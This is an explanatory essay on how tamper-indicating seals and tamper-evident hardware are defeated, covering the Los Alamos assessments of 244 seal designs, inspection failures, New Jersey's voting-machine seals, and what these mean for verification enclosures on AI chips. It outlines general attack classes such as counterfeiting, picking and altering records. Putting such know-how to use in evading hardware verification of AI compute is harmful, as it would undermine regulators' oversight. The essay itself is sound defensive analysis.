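# Defeat of tamper-indicating seals and tamper-evident hardware, and what it means for governing AI chips

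## What a seal does and how it differs from a lock

A tamper-indicating seal is a device or material meant to leave lasting evidence that someone has opened a container. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found quick, cheap ways to open and reclose all 244 seal designs it studied without detection by the usual inspection.

Forty-six of those designs were in use for nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to reveal whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Most seals have more ordinary uses. People have used them for at least 7,000 years. In the ancient Near East, owners pressed carved stones into the clay stoppers of jars, and anyone who opened a jar destroyed a pattern that was hard to reproduce. In the 1880s and 1890s, inventors patented cheap disposable seals for railway boxcars, so that a railway could skip the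 inventory if the seal arrived intact. Roger Johnston, the physicist who led the Los Alamos team, estimated in 2006 that people in the United States install or inspect well over 10 million seals a day, or more than 200 million counting the tamper-evident packaging on food and medicine.

Researchers have recently proposed similar protection for accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. A regulator or foreign government could use devices on or near the chips to check whether an AI developer follows a rule on computing, provided that nobody has secretly altered the hardware. Seals may provide some assurance that the hardware is unaltered, but people often confuse what seals do with what locks do.

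### Locks, alarms, seals and tags

A front-door lock delays a burglar and may persuade him to try another house, but it rarely stops someone determined to get in. A burglar alarm sends an alert during the break-in, in the hope that police or guards arrive in time. This requires people on standby, and alarms are costly, prone to false alerts, and hard to fit to moving cargo.

A seal shows afterwards that someone got in, but it does not delay the intruder or raise an alarm. The foil under the cap of a painkiller bottle, for example, is easy to tear but protects the contents because it is hard to put back. Johnston points out that finding out about an intrusion some time later is often good enough. Seals can also be light and disposable, they need no keys or combinations, many need no power, and a crew can remove them quickly in an emergency.

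A barrier seal combines a lock and a seal. Shippers put them on the doors of trucks, railcars and freight containers, and some withstand thousands of pounds of force. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, calls the barrier seal a compromise, neither the best lock nor the best seal for a given job. Its strength can mislead buyers, because resistance to bolt cutters doesn't measure how well the device shows that someone has opened it.

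A tag identifies an object, as a licence plate identifies a car. A security tag should be hard to counterfeit and hard to "lift", or move to another object undamaged and unnoticed. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, observe that tags and seals depend on each other. A tag must show tampering, because one that comes off cleanly can't reliably identify an object. A seal needs a unique feature, such as a serial number. If all seals of one model were identical, an intruder could remove one and replace it with another without the inspector noticing. A serial number prevents this simple swap, but only if someone records it when the seal is applied and compares it at inspection.

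### What counts as a defeat

Defeating a seal means opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without being detected. Cutting a seal off a container does not defeat it, because the inspector will find it damaged or missing, and the seal is there to provide that evidence.

Detection depends on who inspects the seal and how. Johnston and Garcia's earlier study of 94 seals, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, defines a defeat as entry that leaves no evidence the inspection protocol for that seal can detect. A reclosed seal might pass a warehouse clerk's glance but fail under a microscope. It counts as defeated in the warehouse if the procedure there requires only a glance. A claim that a seal can be defeated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inspection.

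A seal also reveals an intrusion only when someone inspects it. Entry changes the seal's state by, for example, tearing a film, breaking a fibre or flipping a memory cell. That change must stay recognisable to a person or a reading device until the next inspection, and the intruder may have unsupervised access to the seal in the meantime. According to Johnston, existing seals detect entry well enough, but their main weakness is that they store the evidence poorly during this interval.

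The procedures around a seal matter as much as the seal itself. The Los Alamos team calls these procedures the use protocol, which covers purchase, storage, installation, inspection, record-keeping, disposal and staff training. Johnston and Garcia hold that a seal is no better than its use protocol, and that defeating a seal mostly means fooling people, whereas defeating a safe mostly means beating hardware. Johnston thinks a seal can detect tampering effectively if its users are diligent and understand the likely attacks, though he expects that someone will always be able to defeat any seal.

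### Resisting, recording and responding

Makers of secure computer hardware use a related vocabulary, in which the term "tamper-proof" deserves distrust. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence*, marketing departments like the term, while the engineers who build the devices regard it as an aspiration. For seals it is close to a contradiction, because a seal that nobody could tamper with could not leave evidence of tampering.

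Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey from IBM's research division, separates three kinds of protection that do more definite things.

A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or modify. Weingart's example is the thick steel case of a cash machine. An intruder needs time, effort and tools to get through it, but if he works neatly and replaces whatever he removed, the owner may never learn of the break-in.

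A tamper-evident device is hard to open without leaving signs that an inspector can find. It does not stop the intrusion, so it is useful only when someone inspects it afterward. Weingart's examples include brittle covers and seals, and white paint that bleeds red when someone cuts or scratches it. He adds that such a device works only where an audit policy exists and people follow it.

A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion and responds immediately. Where guards are present, it may sound an alarm. An isolated device typically erases the secret it holds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip enclosure that would erase the keys an AI chip uses to sign statements about itself and could also permanently disable the chip. The protection takes effect without an inspector, but the device has to determine whether an attack is happening without human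 help.

Designers can combine the three. Weingart suggests putting a tamper-evident layer over a tamper-resistant one. If the inner layer takes days to get through, a regular audit may find damage to the outer layer before the attacker has finished.

### False alarms and missed tampering

An inspector can raise a false alarm by suspecting a seal that nobody has touched, or miss tampering by passing a seal that somebody has defeated.

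Missed tampering and false alarms are linked because untouched seals do not all look alike. They get scratched in transit, they fade, and some leave the factory with slight defects. A defeated seal may carry similar marks. The inspector has to decide how odd a seal must look before she reports it, and wherever she sets that threshold, she will report some untouched seals and pass some defeated ones. A stricter threshold catches more tampering but also flags more untouched seals. Johnston and Garcia describe this trade-off as the usual case. An inspector can avoid it only with better information, such as a genuine seal to compare with the suspect one or a photograph from the day of installation.

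Volunteers made both errors in one of the Los Alamos experiments, which asked them to pick out the team's counterfeits of ancient-style clay seal impressions. They were wrong nearly a third of the time. Johnston writes that they also called far too many impressions fake, although the team had told them that only a small minority were. Johnston and Garcia see this "artificial paranoia" in seal experiments generally. People who know they are being tested are on high alert, so a laboratory trial may well overstate how much tampering they would catch on an ordinary working day.

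It may seem that a security programme should simply accept false alarms as the price of vigilance. Some simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose that inspectors check 10,000 seals, that 10 of these have been defeated, and that the inspectors flag 90 percent of the defeated seals but only 1 percent of the untouched ones. Real inspectors would be pleased with such figures. They flag 9 defeated seals and about 100 untouched ones, so roughly eleven accusations in twelve are false. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever tampering is rare.)

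An accusation of tampering may stop a shipment, put an employee under suspicion or, between governments, start a dispute over whether one of them has cheated. Johnston and Garcia judge that in most applications a false alarm is about as undesirable as missed tampering. They say inspectors usually know this, which presumably makes them slow to report suspected tampering. Frequent false alarms also cause missed tampering, because guards who have answered the same false alarm several nights in a row respond late to the next one or switch the system off.

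False alarms matter less when suspicion is easy to act on. The owner of an inexpensive item can discard it if its seal looks doubtful, and an inspector with access to reliable forensic examination can flag any doubtful seal for the laboratory to check. AI accelerators are expensive, so discarding them on suspicion is rarely practical. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of how to build verification hardware into AI data centres, includes a low rate of false positives among its design goals because false positives disrupt operations. If an enclosure disables the chip when it senses an intrusion, a false alarm would destroy the chip.

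### Compromise recording

Under the computer security principle of compromise recording, a mechanism that reliably records a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles that are still in textbooks. They then added two from physical security, including compromise recording, that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers.

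They give the example of a tactical plan. A commander who knows the enemy has seen the plan can draw up a different one, which makes the compromised version worthless. To illustrate the mechanism, they describe an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but he will damage the cabinet in doing so, and the next legitimate user will notice.

Detecting a breach can substitute for preventing it only if the owner can still act usefully on the knowledge. In the case of the tactical plan, a record of the theft gives no protection if the commander learns of it after the battle or has no other plan to adopt.

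Saltzer and Schroeder argued that once someone has broken a computer system's security, it is difficult to guarantee that anyone will discover it. There is usually no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and erase the system's own records of the tampering. Smith (2012), reviewing their design principles, found that compromise recording had nonetheless become an essential feature of secure systems, in the form of event logs and audits. Saltzer and Schroeder's objection still applies to any log that an intruder can edit.

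Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computers could reliably record a compromise, because an attacker can restore altered files, whereas broken objects stay broken. But a padlocked cabinet records a theft only if the thief cannot repair it or replace it with an identical one. Studies of seals have tested that assumption, and the results do not favour it. Johnston's criticism of physical seals is nearly the same as Saltzer and Schroeder's criticism of computers. An adversary can too easily hide or erase the evidence of tampering, or substitute a fresh counterfeit that shows none. Physical evidence may still be harder to undo than a log entry, but how much harder depends on the seal and the inspection, and has to be tested.

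### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of adversary

A company that seals a truck is usually protecting its own goods against strangers. When a seal is used to verify an agreement, the party it is meant to catch commonly keeps the sealed object on its own premises. That party, the prover, must show that it is keeping a rule, and the party that checks is the verifier. The verifier sees the object only at inspections, so the prover has time alone with the seal between visits.

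How a prover uses that opportunity depends on what it fears. A covert adversary cheats only if it can stay undetected. Petrie and Aarne classify AI developers under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. Such a company has to worry about whistleblowers, so they expect it to limit any tampering to a few trusted employees and a small number of devices, which it might report as lost. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a large known case of such deception, in which dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let cars pass tests they should have failed. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty is also a covert adversary, but it has far greater means, perhaps including hundreds of specialists and a role in designing the hardware meant to constrain it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that covert evasion might bring significant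 economic or military advantages, so both companies and states could have a strong incentive to cheat.

An overt adversary is willing to break the rule openly, so it has no reason to reclose a seal. If it cuts the seal off, the seal will have worked as intended, but the verifier will have lost all control over what the chip does next. The US think tank CNAS (2024) similarly distinguishes between covertly and openly adversarial settings, adds a milder, "minimally adversarial" one, and suggests that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough in some cases.

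According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is enough to verify what a prover has done, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A state prepared to be caught would have little reason to use a verification system. But to guarantee what the chips will do in future, even after their owner has renounced the agreement, the enclosure must be tamper-responsive and disable the accelerator before an attacker can get round the rule or extract the keys.

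## Where a seal can fail

An intruder can attack a seal before it is on the container. Johnston counts at least 105 ways to attack seals, most of which fall into ten classes. In several of these classes, the intruder attacks the factory, the ledger, the reading device or the staff rather than the seal on the container. A weakness at any one of these points can defeat the precautions taken at the others, so it helps to follow a seal in order from manufacture to disposal.

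### Before the seal goes on

An attacker can put a defect into a seal at the factory, in shipping or in storage, and exploit it later. The Los Alamos team calls this a backdoor attack. An attacker can also get a duplicate seal from the factory by ordering one, breaking in, or bribing, coercing or deceiving an employee. The duplicate is hard to tell from the original because the same machines made both.

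The defence is mostly careful purchasing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Pressure-Sensitive and Tamper-Indicating Device Seals for Material Control and Accounting Use* (2009), a draft guide for companies that hold nuclear material, advises buyers to get the manufacturer's assurance that the seals are unique, that no other customer will receive them, and that the masters will stay under control. It also recommends a unique logo and serial number on every seal. But Appel (2011) reports in *Security Seals on Voting Machines* that many manufacturers will sell a customer any range of serial numbers, even one that someone else has already bought.

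The next weak point is the storeroom, because a thief who can steal a genuine unissued seal has little need to forge one. The usual countermeasure is to lock up these seals and log each one that leaves. But an intruder can still practise on samples, which Johnston and Garcia say most manufacturers give away free. They think it unreasonable to assume that an adversary has none.

During installation, an insider can apply the wrong seal, or seal a door without closing it properly so that an accomplice can get in without touching the seal. If the accomplice then shuts the door, even an excellent inspector will pass the seal, because nobody has tampered with it. Having a second person watch the sealing and sign the record makes this harder.

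Seals can also fail because of honest mistakes at installation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found wire seals that staff had fitted too loosely, and adhesive seals on surfaces where nobody had properly tested whether removal would leave a mark. In its draft guide, the commission tells users to test each adhesive seal on the actual containers. Adhesives take minutes to days to reach full strength, so whoever applies the seal should keep custody of the container until then.

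### While nobody is looking

Once the seal is on, the intruder may be able to pick it, which means opening it without damage. If he damages it, he may be able to repair or hide the damage. Otherwise he can replace the seal with a counterfeit.

In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues trace these attacks to what they consider a fundamental design flaw: conventional seals store evidence of entry poorly until inspection. The intruder has possession of that evidence in the meantime.

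The intruder also knows what he has to produce, because the sign that all is well is an undamaged seal with the right number on it, which anyone walking past the container can see. The team's alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, stores a secret and erases it on entry, so an intruder who doesn't know the secret has nothing to copy.

The flaw matters more when the intruder has more time and resources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds that any seal can be defeated given enough of both, so a seal should be judged by whether an intruder can defeat it under the conditions of use. A thief inside a high-security nuclear storage area may have only minutes, and guards limit what he can carry in. If a seal is meant to show that a country has left its nuclear weapons in long-term storage, the presumed adversary has months and essentially unlimited resources. A prover that keeps sealed equipment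 on its own premises is much closer to the second situation. More frequent inspections reduce the time it has, but not its resources.

The intruder may also find it easier to change the records. If he fits a new seal and changes the recorded number to match, the inspector will see no discrepancy. He might also replace the whole container with an identical one bearing a new seal, and an accurate record of the old number may then be the only thing that reveals the switch. The records therefore need as much protection as the seals, and people with access to the containers should not be able to edit the records.

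### What the inspector checks

Defeating a seal mostly means fooling people, so the intruder only has to restore the seal well enough for the inspector to accept it.

*Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) says people often overlook that an adversary may need only to mimic a seal's superficial appearance, and perhaps its apparent performance, which is much easier than true counterfeiting. If an inspector reads only the serial number, a copy with the right number will pass whatever its other faults. A hologram or an invisible ink mark adds security only if somebody checks it, and even then it may not help against an intruder who reuses the original seal.

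Inspectors can still miss tampering when they use electronic readers. An intruder can tamper with the reader or imitate its signals, and Johnston found that inspectors trust readers too much. They accept a good reading even when the seal has obvious physical signs of tampering. Users can protect the reader and require inspectors to examine the seal as well.

Experts can also miss tampering. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify which food and drug packages had been opened. The experts did no better than random guessing, although an undergraduate had done the tampering quickly with ordinary materials. The test was brief and used consumer packaging, which Johnston considers poorly designed, so it does not measure how well a trained inspector would do with a familiar cargo seal. But the result suggests that general expertise is a poor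 substitute for knowing what a particular seal looks like after an attack.

The computer security expert Avi Rubin reached a similar view after experimenting with the tamper-evident tape on voting machines. *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, quotes his belief that with great effort and concentration he could tell peeled tape from untouched tape. But he had not seen election workers take that care each time they opened and closed the machines, so they would have missed tampering that he could catch. In *Summary of Common Security Mistakes*, Johnston and Warner (2011) say that one mistake election officials make is assuming that tampering with a seal will be obvious.

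Some inspectors report that they have checked a seal without ever looking at it. Johnston calls this practice, known in the navy as "gundecking", a real problem for many tamper-detection programmes.

After the inspection, someone removes the seal and disposes of it. Whoever removes it can also open it and examine parts that were hidden during use. Discarded seals can provide parts for counterfeits, and Johnston finds many companies careless about disposal. Companies should destroy used seals thoroughly or lock them away.

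### Why the remedies go unused

Most of these failures have remedies. Johnston and colleagues judged that 60 percent of the attacks they devised had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and that another 27 percent had feasible ones that cost more or were more complicated. Some countermeasures involve small changes to the seal, but more often they change how people install and inspect it. For example, inspectors could compare a suspect seal with a genuine one, which few of them have at hand.

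Training is harder to provide. The team thinks that inspectors need to study the weaknesses of the specific seal they use, handle many samples of attacked seals, and practise. Many users won't pay for this, even in high-security applications. Manufacturers are reluctant to help because publishing a countermeasure draws attention to the weakness it addresses.

Another obstacle, according to Johnston and Garcia, is that reassurance can stop people from acting. Security managers who have just seen a seal defeated are distressed and ask whether there is a simple countermeasure. There usually is, but once they hear this they relax and never put it into practice. When managers do change their procedures, the changes can introduce new vulnerabilities, so the seal needs another assessment, which it rarely gets.

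The team's rule is that a seal is no better than its use protocol. Johnston even says that a modest seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated seal used poorly.

### Four grades of defeat

Johnston and Garcia treat the defeat of a seal as a matter of degree and probability, because an inspector will sometimes miss a crude attack and sometimes catch a subtle one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of an attack that works half the time and leaves obvious damage the other half. A report that such a seal can be defeated should also mention the attacker's risk of getting caught.

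The Los Alamos team deals with part of this problem by grading each defeat according to the most thorough inspection it survives:

- **Type 1:** the inspector follows the normal or recommended procedure.
- **Type 2:** the inspector makes an unusually careful visual examination of the outside of the seal.
- **Type 3:** the inspector opens the seal and carefully examines the inside as well as the outside.
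- **Type 4:** the inspector uses state-of-the-art forensic techniques to look for signs of tampering.

Suppose a seal is a small plastic case with a serial number on the outside and a catch on the inside. An intruder opens it, takes what he wants and closes it again. The catch has cracked, but the outside is unmarked. A guard who checks the number against the ledger passes the seal, and so does a supervisor who examines the case for five minutes under a bright lamp. A third inspector finds the crack by removing the seal and opening it.

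The intruder has defeated the seal if the guard or the supervisor checks it, but not if the third inspector does. The team would call this a type 2 defeat at a site where staff normally compare numbers, but would not count it as a defeat at a site where staff routinely open every seal after removal. The second site gets more protection, even if it uses exactly the same seal.

The team can't prove that a defeat is type 4, because it would have to show that no technology anywhere could detect the tampering. It gave the label to about 15 percent of its defeats because it knew of no technology that could. A single successful forensic test on any of these would be enough to withdraw its label. An intruder also can't be sure that no laboratory will find a trace he has left, which is a reason to archive used seals from important sites instead of crushing them.

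### New Jersey's voting machines

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, saw New Jersey try to fix a problem with how it sealed its voting machines by changing the seals. Most of the state's counties used a computerised machine that kept no paper record of individual votes. Its vote-counting software was on a few memory chips, and anyone who replaced one of them could make the machine miscount in that election and later ones. During a lawsuit over whether such machines were constitutional, it became clear that the state intended to rely mainly on seals to prevent such tampering.

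Appel testified as an expert against the state's seals, so his account comes from one side of the case, but much of it rests on officials' own testimony and the judge's written opinion.

Until 2008 the voting machines had a plastic strap seal on the cartridge that stored the votes. The cover over the chips had a hole for a seal, but the hole was empty on the machines Appel examined. When the polls closed, poll workers were supposed to cut the strap and write down its number. Appel looked at 50 results forms from the February 2008 primary, and half of them had a seal number. In November he and his team watched five precincts close, and in two of them the workers left the seals on the floor. Poll workers received two hours of training for the whole job, and the three county manuals he read did not explain what the seals were for or how to inspect them. No county clerk refused to certify an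 election because the numbers were missing.

After the plaintiffs submitted a critical report in September 2008, the state added three more seals of different kinds to protect the chips in time for the presidential election. Appel, then an amateur with seals, found ways to defeat all three, as well as the strap. The state abandoned these seals and proposed four new ones in December.

In court, he removed and replaced every seal in this third set in less than 45 minutes. He estimated that replacing a chip in a machine with no seals would take about 7 minutes. He also handed the judge, Linda Feinberg, two seals of the same model, one of which he had tampered with. "For the record, I can't see any difference," she said. She could see the marks after hearing the explanation, though her opinion describes them as subtle. She had no training in seals, so her failure does not show that a trained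 inspector would have missed the marks, but the state had no plan to train inspectors.

In March 2009 the state presented a fourth set of seals, with six kinds in nine places on each machine. In a demonstration, its director of elections ruined nine adhesive seals in a row before he found one he could use. The seals he did apply had gaps that an inspector might have mistaken for tampering. The plaintiffs had by then brought in Roger Johnston. Princeton CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say* explains that he testified unpaid and in a private capacity. He defeated these seals in court too. He told the judge that he had never seen so many seals on one system, and that even nuclear safeguards used three at most. He thought the extra seals made the machines less secure, because inspectors would need more training and could give each seal less attention.

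The fifth set may never have existed. A seal company announced in August 2009 that the state had selected its products, but a year later the state had still not chosen any seals.

Judge Feinberg ruled in February 2010 that the state must write a seal use protocol, with a training curriculum and standard procedures for recording serial numbers. The state missed the July deadline, then submitted a document that Appel compares to a draft table of contents. Its next version, in September, still didn't specify which seals the state would use, and the court gave the state ten more days.

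Appel judged each set of seals against eight conditions and held that the seals are likely to be ineffective if any one is missing. Four concern the seal and its position. The seal must be in place whenever an attacker has access, the attacker must have no way around it, and it must be hard to put the same seal back or substitute another without leaving evidence. The other four concern the people using the seals, who must keep organised and protected records, inspect the seals regularly against those records, train the inspectors, and act on what they report. Buying new seals could at best have met the first four conditions. Officials' testimony in the case showed that they had taken no significant steps to design a protocol, so the other four went unmet however good the seals were.

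Appel still thought the judge was too optimistic about what a protocol could do for this machine. Maintenance workers had to remove the cover every year or two to change batteries, so some insiders had access to the chips while the main seals were off. The machines stood unattended for days in places such as school gymnasiums and church basements. Other researchers had shown two ways to rig the machine without disturbing any seals. Appel expects seals to work better on a container designed for them, over a limited period, against people with limited access, and in an institution with good reasons to report anomalies.

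The seals also created a new way to discredit an election. Someone can cut the seals and leave them for officials to find, without changing any votes.

A more basic problem is who should inspect the seals. Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), a post by Appel, points out that election officials both keep the machines and check the seals, even though the votes inside may remove their own government from office. The prover is in effect inspecting itself. Dishonest officials could hire incompetent inspectors or neglect to train them, and even honest officials have to convince the losing candidates.

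In the 1890s, witnesses from every party watched the ballot box all day. For seals to give the same assurance, party witnesses and members of the public would need training on the specific seals used, and the public would have to be able to debate why those seals were chosen. Appel doubted that this was practical and knew of no election that had tried it.

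## What the vulnerability assessments measured

Appel's demonstrations covered a few seals on one kind of voting machine. Most of the evidence about seals in general comes from the Los Alamos team, which collected seal designs over more than a decade and published results on them four times.

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) covers 79 passive seals, which work without electrical power. Some were in use or under consideration for nuclear security, arms control and radioactive waste management. The team learned to defeat all 79 with quick, low-tech methods.

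In 1996 Johnston and Garcia extended the collection to 94 designs and demonstrated 132 defeats, one to three per design. The largest groups were adhesive tapes (28 designs), metal cables (18) and plastic seals (13). Only three of the 94 designs were electronic, so the results are weak evidence about electronic seals.

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks and included more high-tech seals. Its abstract describes 198 "additional" seals, but a conference paper by Johnston and Garcia gives 198 as the number of designs the team had defeated in those 289 ways. The figure is almost certainly the running total, because adding it to the earlier 94 would make 292, more than the total of 244 that Johnston and colleagues gave in 2006. By then they had demonstrated 393 attacks, between one and eight per seal, and had looked at about 200 other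 seals in less detail, with similar results.

Each report enlarged the one before, so the four amount to one long study rather than an original with three replications. The 2006 figures also reappear in later publications from Argonne National Laboratory, where Johnston later ran a team with the same name as the Los Alamos team. These include Argonne's web page *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* and Johnston and Warner's slides, *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*. Citations of "the Argonne study" of 244 seals therefore refer to the Los Alamos measurements.

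### The attackers and their rules

The Los Alamos team included physicists, mechanical technicians, an industrial psychologist, an artist, a former car-body repairman and students with security clearances. Johnston thinks smart alecks, tinkerers and loophole finders tend to be good at this work.

Johnston describes a twelve-step process. The assessors first find out how people really use the seal, and they talk to low-level staff because managers and manufacturers often have an unrealistic picture. They handle the seal and then brainstorm attacks without criticizing any idea, however absurd. Next they pick out the promising ideas, develop some of them far enough to judge whether they would work, and devise countermeasures. In the last four steps they perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, test them rigorously, and test the countermeasures rigorously. Sponsors rarely pay for these four steps,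 which are slow and expensive. According to Johnston, the steps also make security managers uncomfortable by showing vividly that the weaknesses exist.

To succeed, an attack had to get past the seal's inspection protocol. Johnston and Garcia used only low-tech attacks, with fairly cheap tools and supplies that the public can buy and one person can easily carry. They allowed themselves a home or commercial machine shop and any help that a manufacturer or user would give to anyone who asked. Some defeats took a lot of practice or the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but many required neither. The team had access to a national laboratory's equipment but reported that it had never encountered a seal that required it.

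### Times and costs

| | 1995 | 1996 | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal designs in the collection | 79 | 94 | 198 | 244 |
| Attacks demonstrated | – | 132 | 289 | 393 |
| Attacks behind the averages | – | all 132 | – | the fastest on each seal |
| Mean attack time | – | 4.3 minutes | – | 1.4 minutes |
| Median attack time | – | – | – | 43 seconds |
| Shortest and longest times | – | 3 seconds; 125 minutes | – | longest about 30 minutes |
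| Mean cost of a first attack | – | $56 | – | $78 |
| Median cost of a first attack | – | – | – | $5 |
| Median cost of repeating it | – | – | – | 9 cents |
| Median time to devise an attack | – | – | – | 12 minutes |
| Correlation of seal price with attack time | – | 0.08 | – | 0.10 |

The mean defeat times of 4.3 minutes in 1996 and 1.4 minutes in 2006 were calculated differently, so the drop does not show that seals got worse or that the team became three times as fast. In 1996 Johnston and Garcia averaged all their defeats, including the slow ones, while in 2006 the team averaged only the fastest attack on each seal. If one attack on a seal takes one minute and another attack on the same seal takes nine, the 1996 method gives a mean of five minutes and the 2006 method gives one minute.

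Other changes may have contributed. The collection had more than doubled, and the team had spent ten more years looking for quicker attacks. The team may also have timed attacks differently. The 1996 paper gives the time one well-practised person needed to complete the attack, whereas a note to Johnston's 2006 slides counts only time spent at the container. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

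The medians describe a typical seal better than the means, which a few slow or expensive attacks pull up. Half of the seals took 43 seconds or less to defeat, and half required tools and supplies costing $5 or less.

The 43 seconds does not include the time spent learning and practising the attack, making any parts in advance, or reaching the container. Johnston and colleagues say that it often took them much longer to become proficient at an attack than to think of it, but they do not say how long they practised.

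The 43-second figure matters most when the attacker is a thief with only minutes at the container. It would be more useful to know how much skill and preparation the attack requires if a prover keeps the sealed object on its own premises, but the published statistics cover these less well.

The team's defeat of every seal also needs careful interpretation, because its method hardly allowed any other result. Johnston and Garcia hold that an assessment that finds no problems has zero value, and Johnston says it should be redone. They also say that an assessment has no clear end point, so in principle assessors can continue until something works. If each defeat had taken years of effort, an ordinary shipping company would have learned very little from the team's perfect record.

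The team needed a median of 12 minutes, and a mean of 2.3 hours, to devise an attack that succeeded. Johnston calls this perhaps the most telling statistic, and he is probably right, because it implies that most of the attacks were fairly obvious, at least to his colleagues. A newcomer might need longer, since the team had years of experience by then and defeating one cable seal presumably helps with the next. But even if a newcomer needed fifty times as long, the median would be only ten hours.

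### Price and technology

In this collection, a seal's price made almost no difference to how long it took to defeat. The correlation between price and defeat time was 0.08 in 1996 and 0.10 in 2006, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation of 0.10 means that a straight line based on price accounts for 1 percent of the variation in defeat time (0.10 squared).

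The slope of the line was also tiny, with each extra dollar in a seal's price associated with an average of 0.3 seconds more attack time. A buyer who paid $100 more per seal could therefore expect to delay an attacker by about 30 seconds.

Johnston and Garcia found a somewhat stronger relation between the price of a seal and the cost of the attack, with a coefficient of 0.31. Each extra dollar in the price of a seal was associated with about 50 cents more in attack cost. This is still a poor return for the buyer, who pays the extra dollar on every seal, while the attacker can reuse most of his tools.

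High-tech seals, like expensive ones, took little longer to defeat than others. Johnston and Warner report a correlation of 0.19 between attack time and a seal's level of technology, with each step up the team's technology scale adding less than a fifth of a second.

These results show that price was a poor guide for choosing among the seals the team tested, but not that spending money on a seal is useless. A seal's price also covers features such as mechanical strength, weather resistance and electronics, which may do nothing to record an intrusion. Spending one more dollar to remove the particular weakness the team exploited might improve a seal greatly, and the team believed that minor, low-cost changes would make most of the seals much harder to defeat. The results cannot settle this because they compare different designs, not the same design before and after an improvement.

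There are also statistical reasons for caution. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, so a few very expensive seals can largely determine the slope of a straight-line fit, which could hide a real relation among the cheaper seals. Johnston and Garcia checked this in 1996 for seals that cost less than a dollar and found no difference in average defeat time between the cheaper and more expensive ones. The 393 attacks are also not independent, since one seal may contribute eight of them and another only one.

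Finally, attack time is only one aspect of security. Two seals that each take 40 seconds to defeat count as equally secure in the correlation, even if the attack on one would pass any inspection and the attack on the other would be discovered as soon as somebody opened the seal and looked inside.

### Closer inspection and countermeasures

The team's grades of defeat give some idea of how often closer inspection would help. Johnston and Garcia graded 15 percent of the 289 defeats, or roughly 43, as type 4, the hardest to detect. They do not say how the other 85 percent divide among the three lower grades. That breakdown would matter to users, because examining the outside of a seal carefully costs far less than having a forensic laboratory examine it.

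The team identified simple, cheap countermeasures for 60 percent of the attacks and harder ones for another 27 percent. That left only about 13 percent, or some 50 attacks, for which it could identify no feasible countermeasure.

However, these are percentages of attacks, not seals. An intruder needs only one attack that works, so a seal with three known weaknesses is still vulnerable after its user cheaply corrects two of them. The published figures do not show how many seals would have resisted every known attack if their users had adopted all the cheap countermeasures.

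The team demonstrated its attacks, but sponsors seldom funded rigorous testing of the countermeasures, the last of its twelve steps. The 60 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the team's judgement.

### Would an inspector have noticed?

A direct way to test a defeat is to give real inspectors a mix of attacked and untouched seals without telling them which are which. Thorough blind tests like this were rare. According to Johnston and Garcia, sponsors were usually content to hear a description of an attack, watch a demonstration, or look at some attacked seals. Many users had no clear protocol for the attackers to beat. So the team largely judged for itself whether an attack would have escaped notice.

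Johnston argues that extremely realistic tests are probably unnecessary when an attack is simple, quick and cheap, but that they matter when it takes substantial skill, resources or time. This argument is reasonable for judging whether an adversary could carry out the attack, but weaker for judging whether an inspector would notice it, because a quick attack may leave marks that the attacker underestimates.

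The missing tests do not necessarily make the results too pessimistic. When inspectors took part in tests, their managers often sent the best ones, who probably caught more than an average inspector would. The attackers were also at a disadvantage because they often received only one sample and had to return it undamaged, while real adversaries can usually get plenty of seals to practise on. They had limited time and money, and they did not use high-tech attacks. The published data are not enough to calculate how far these influences cancel out.

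In the team's 2006 packaging test, one of the few with published results, experts did no better than chance at identifying which products a student had opened. *Product Authenticity Issues* (Johnston, 2011) reports 71 experts, but Johnston's earlier magazine article reports 72.

Neither account gives the number of packages, the share that the student had tampered with, or the percentage of correct answers, so the test's sensitivity is unknown. If each of the 71 experts judged one package, and half of the packages were untouched, any score between about 38 and 62 percent would have been statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A modest ability to spot tampering might therefore not have shown up. The test would have been more sensitive if each expert judged several packages.

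Two master's theses from the School of Packaging at Michigan State University provide a check from outside the Los Alamos team, using ordinary consumers instead of experts. Sneden did the research for *Testing of Tamper-Resistant Packaging* (1983) in the months after someone in the Chicago area killed several people by putting cyanide into Tylenol capsules. The US government had just required tamper-resistant packaging for many nonprescription medicines, but its rule included no test of whether the packaging worked. Sneden showed people eleven kinds of packages, some untouched and some opened and repaired, and asked whether they thought someone had tampered with them.

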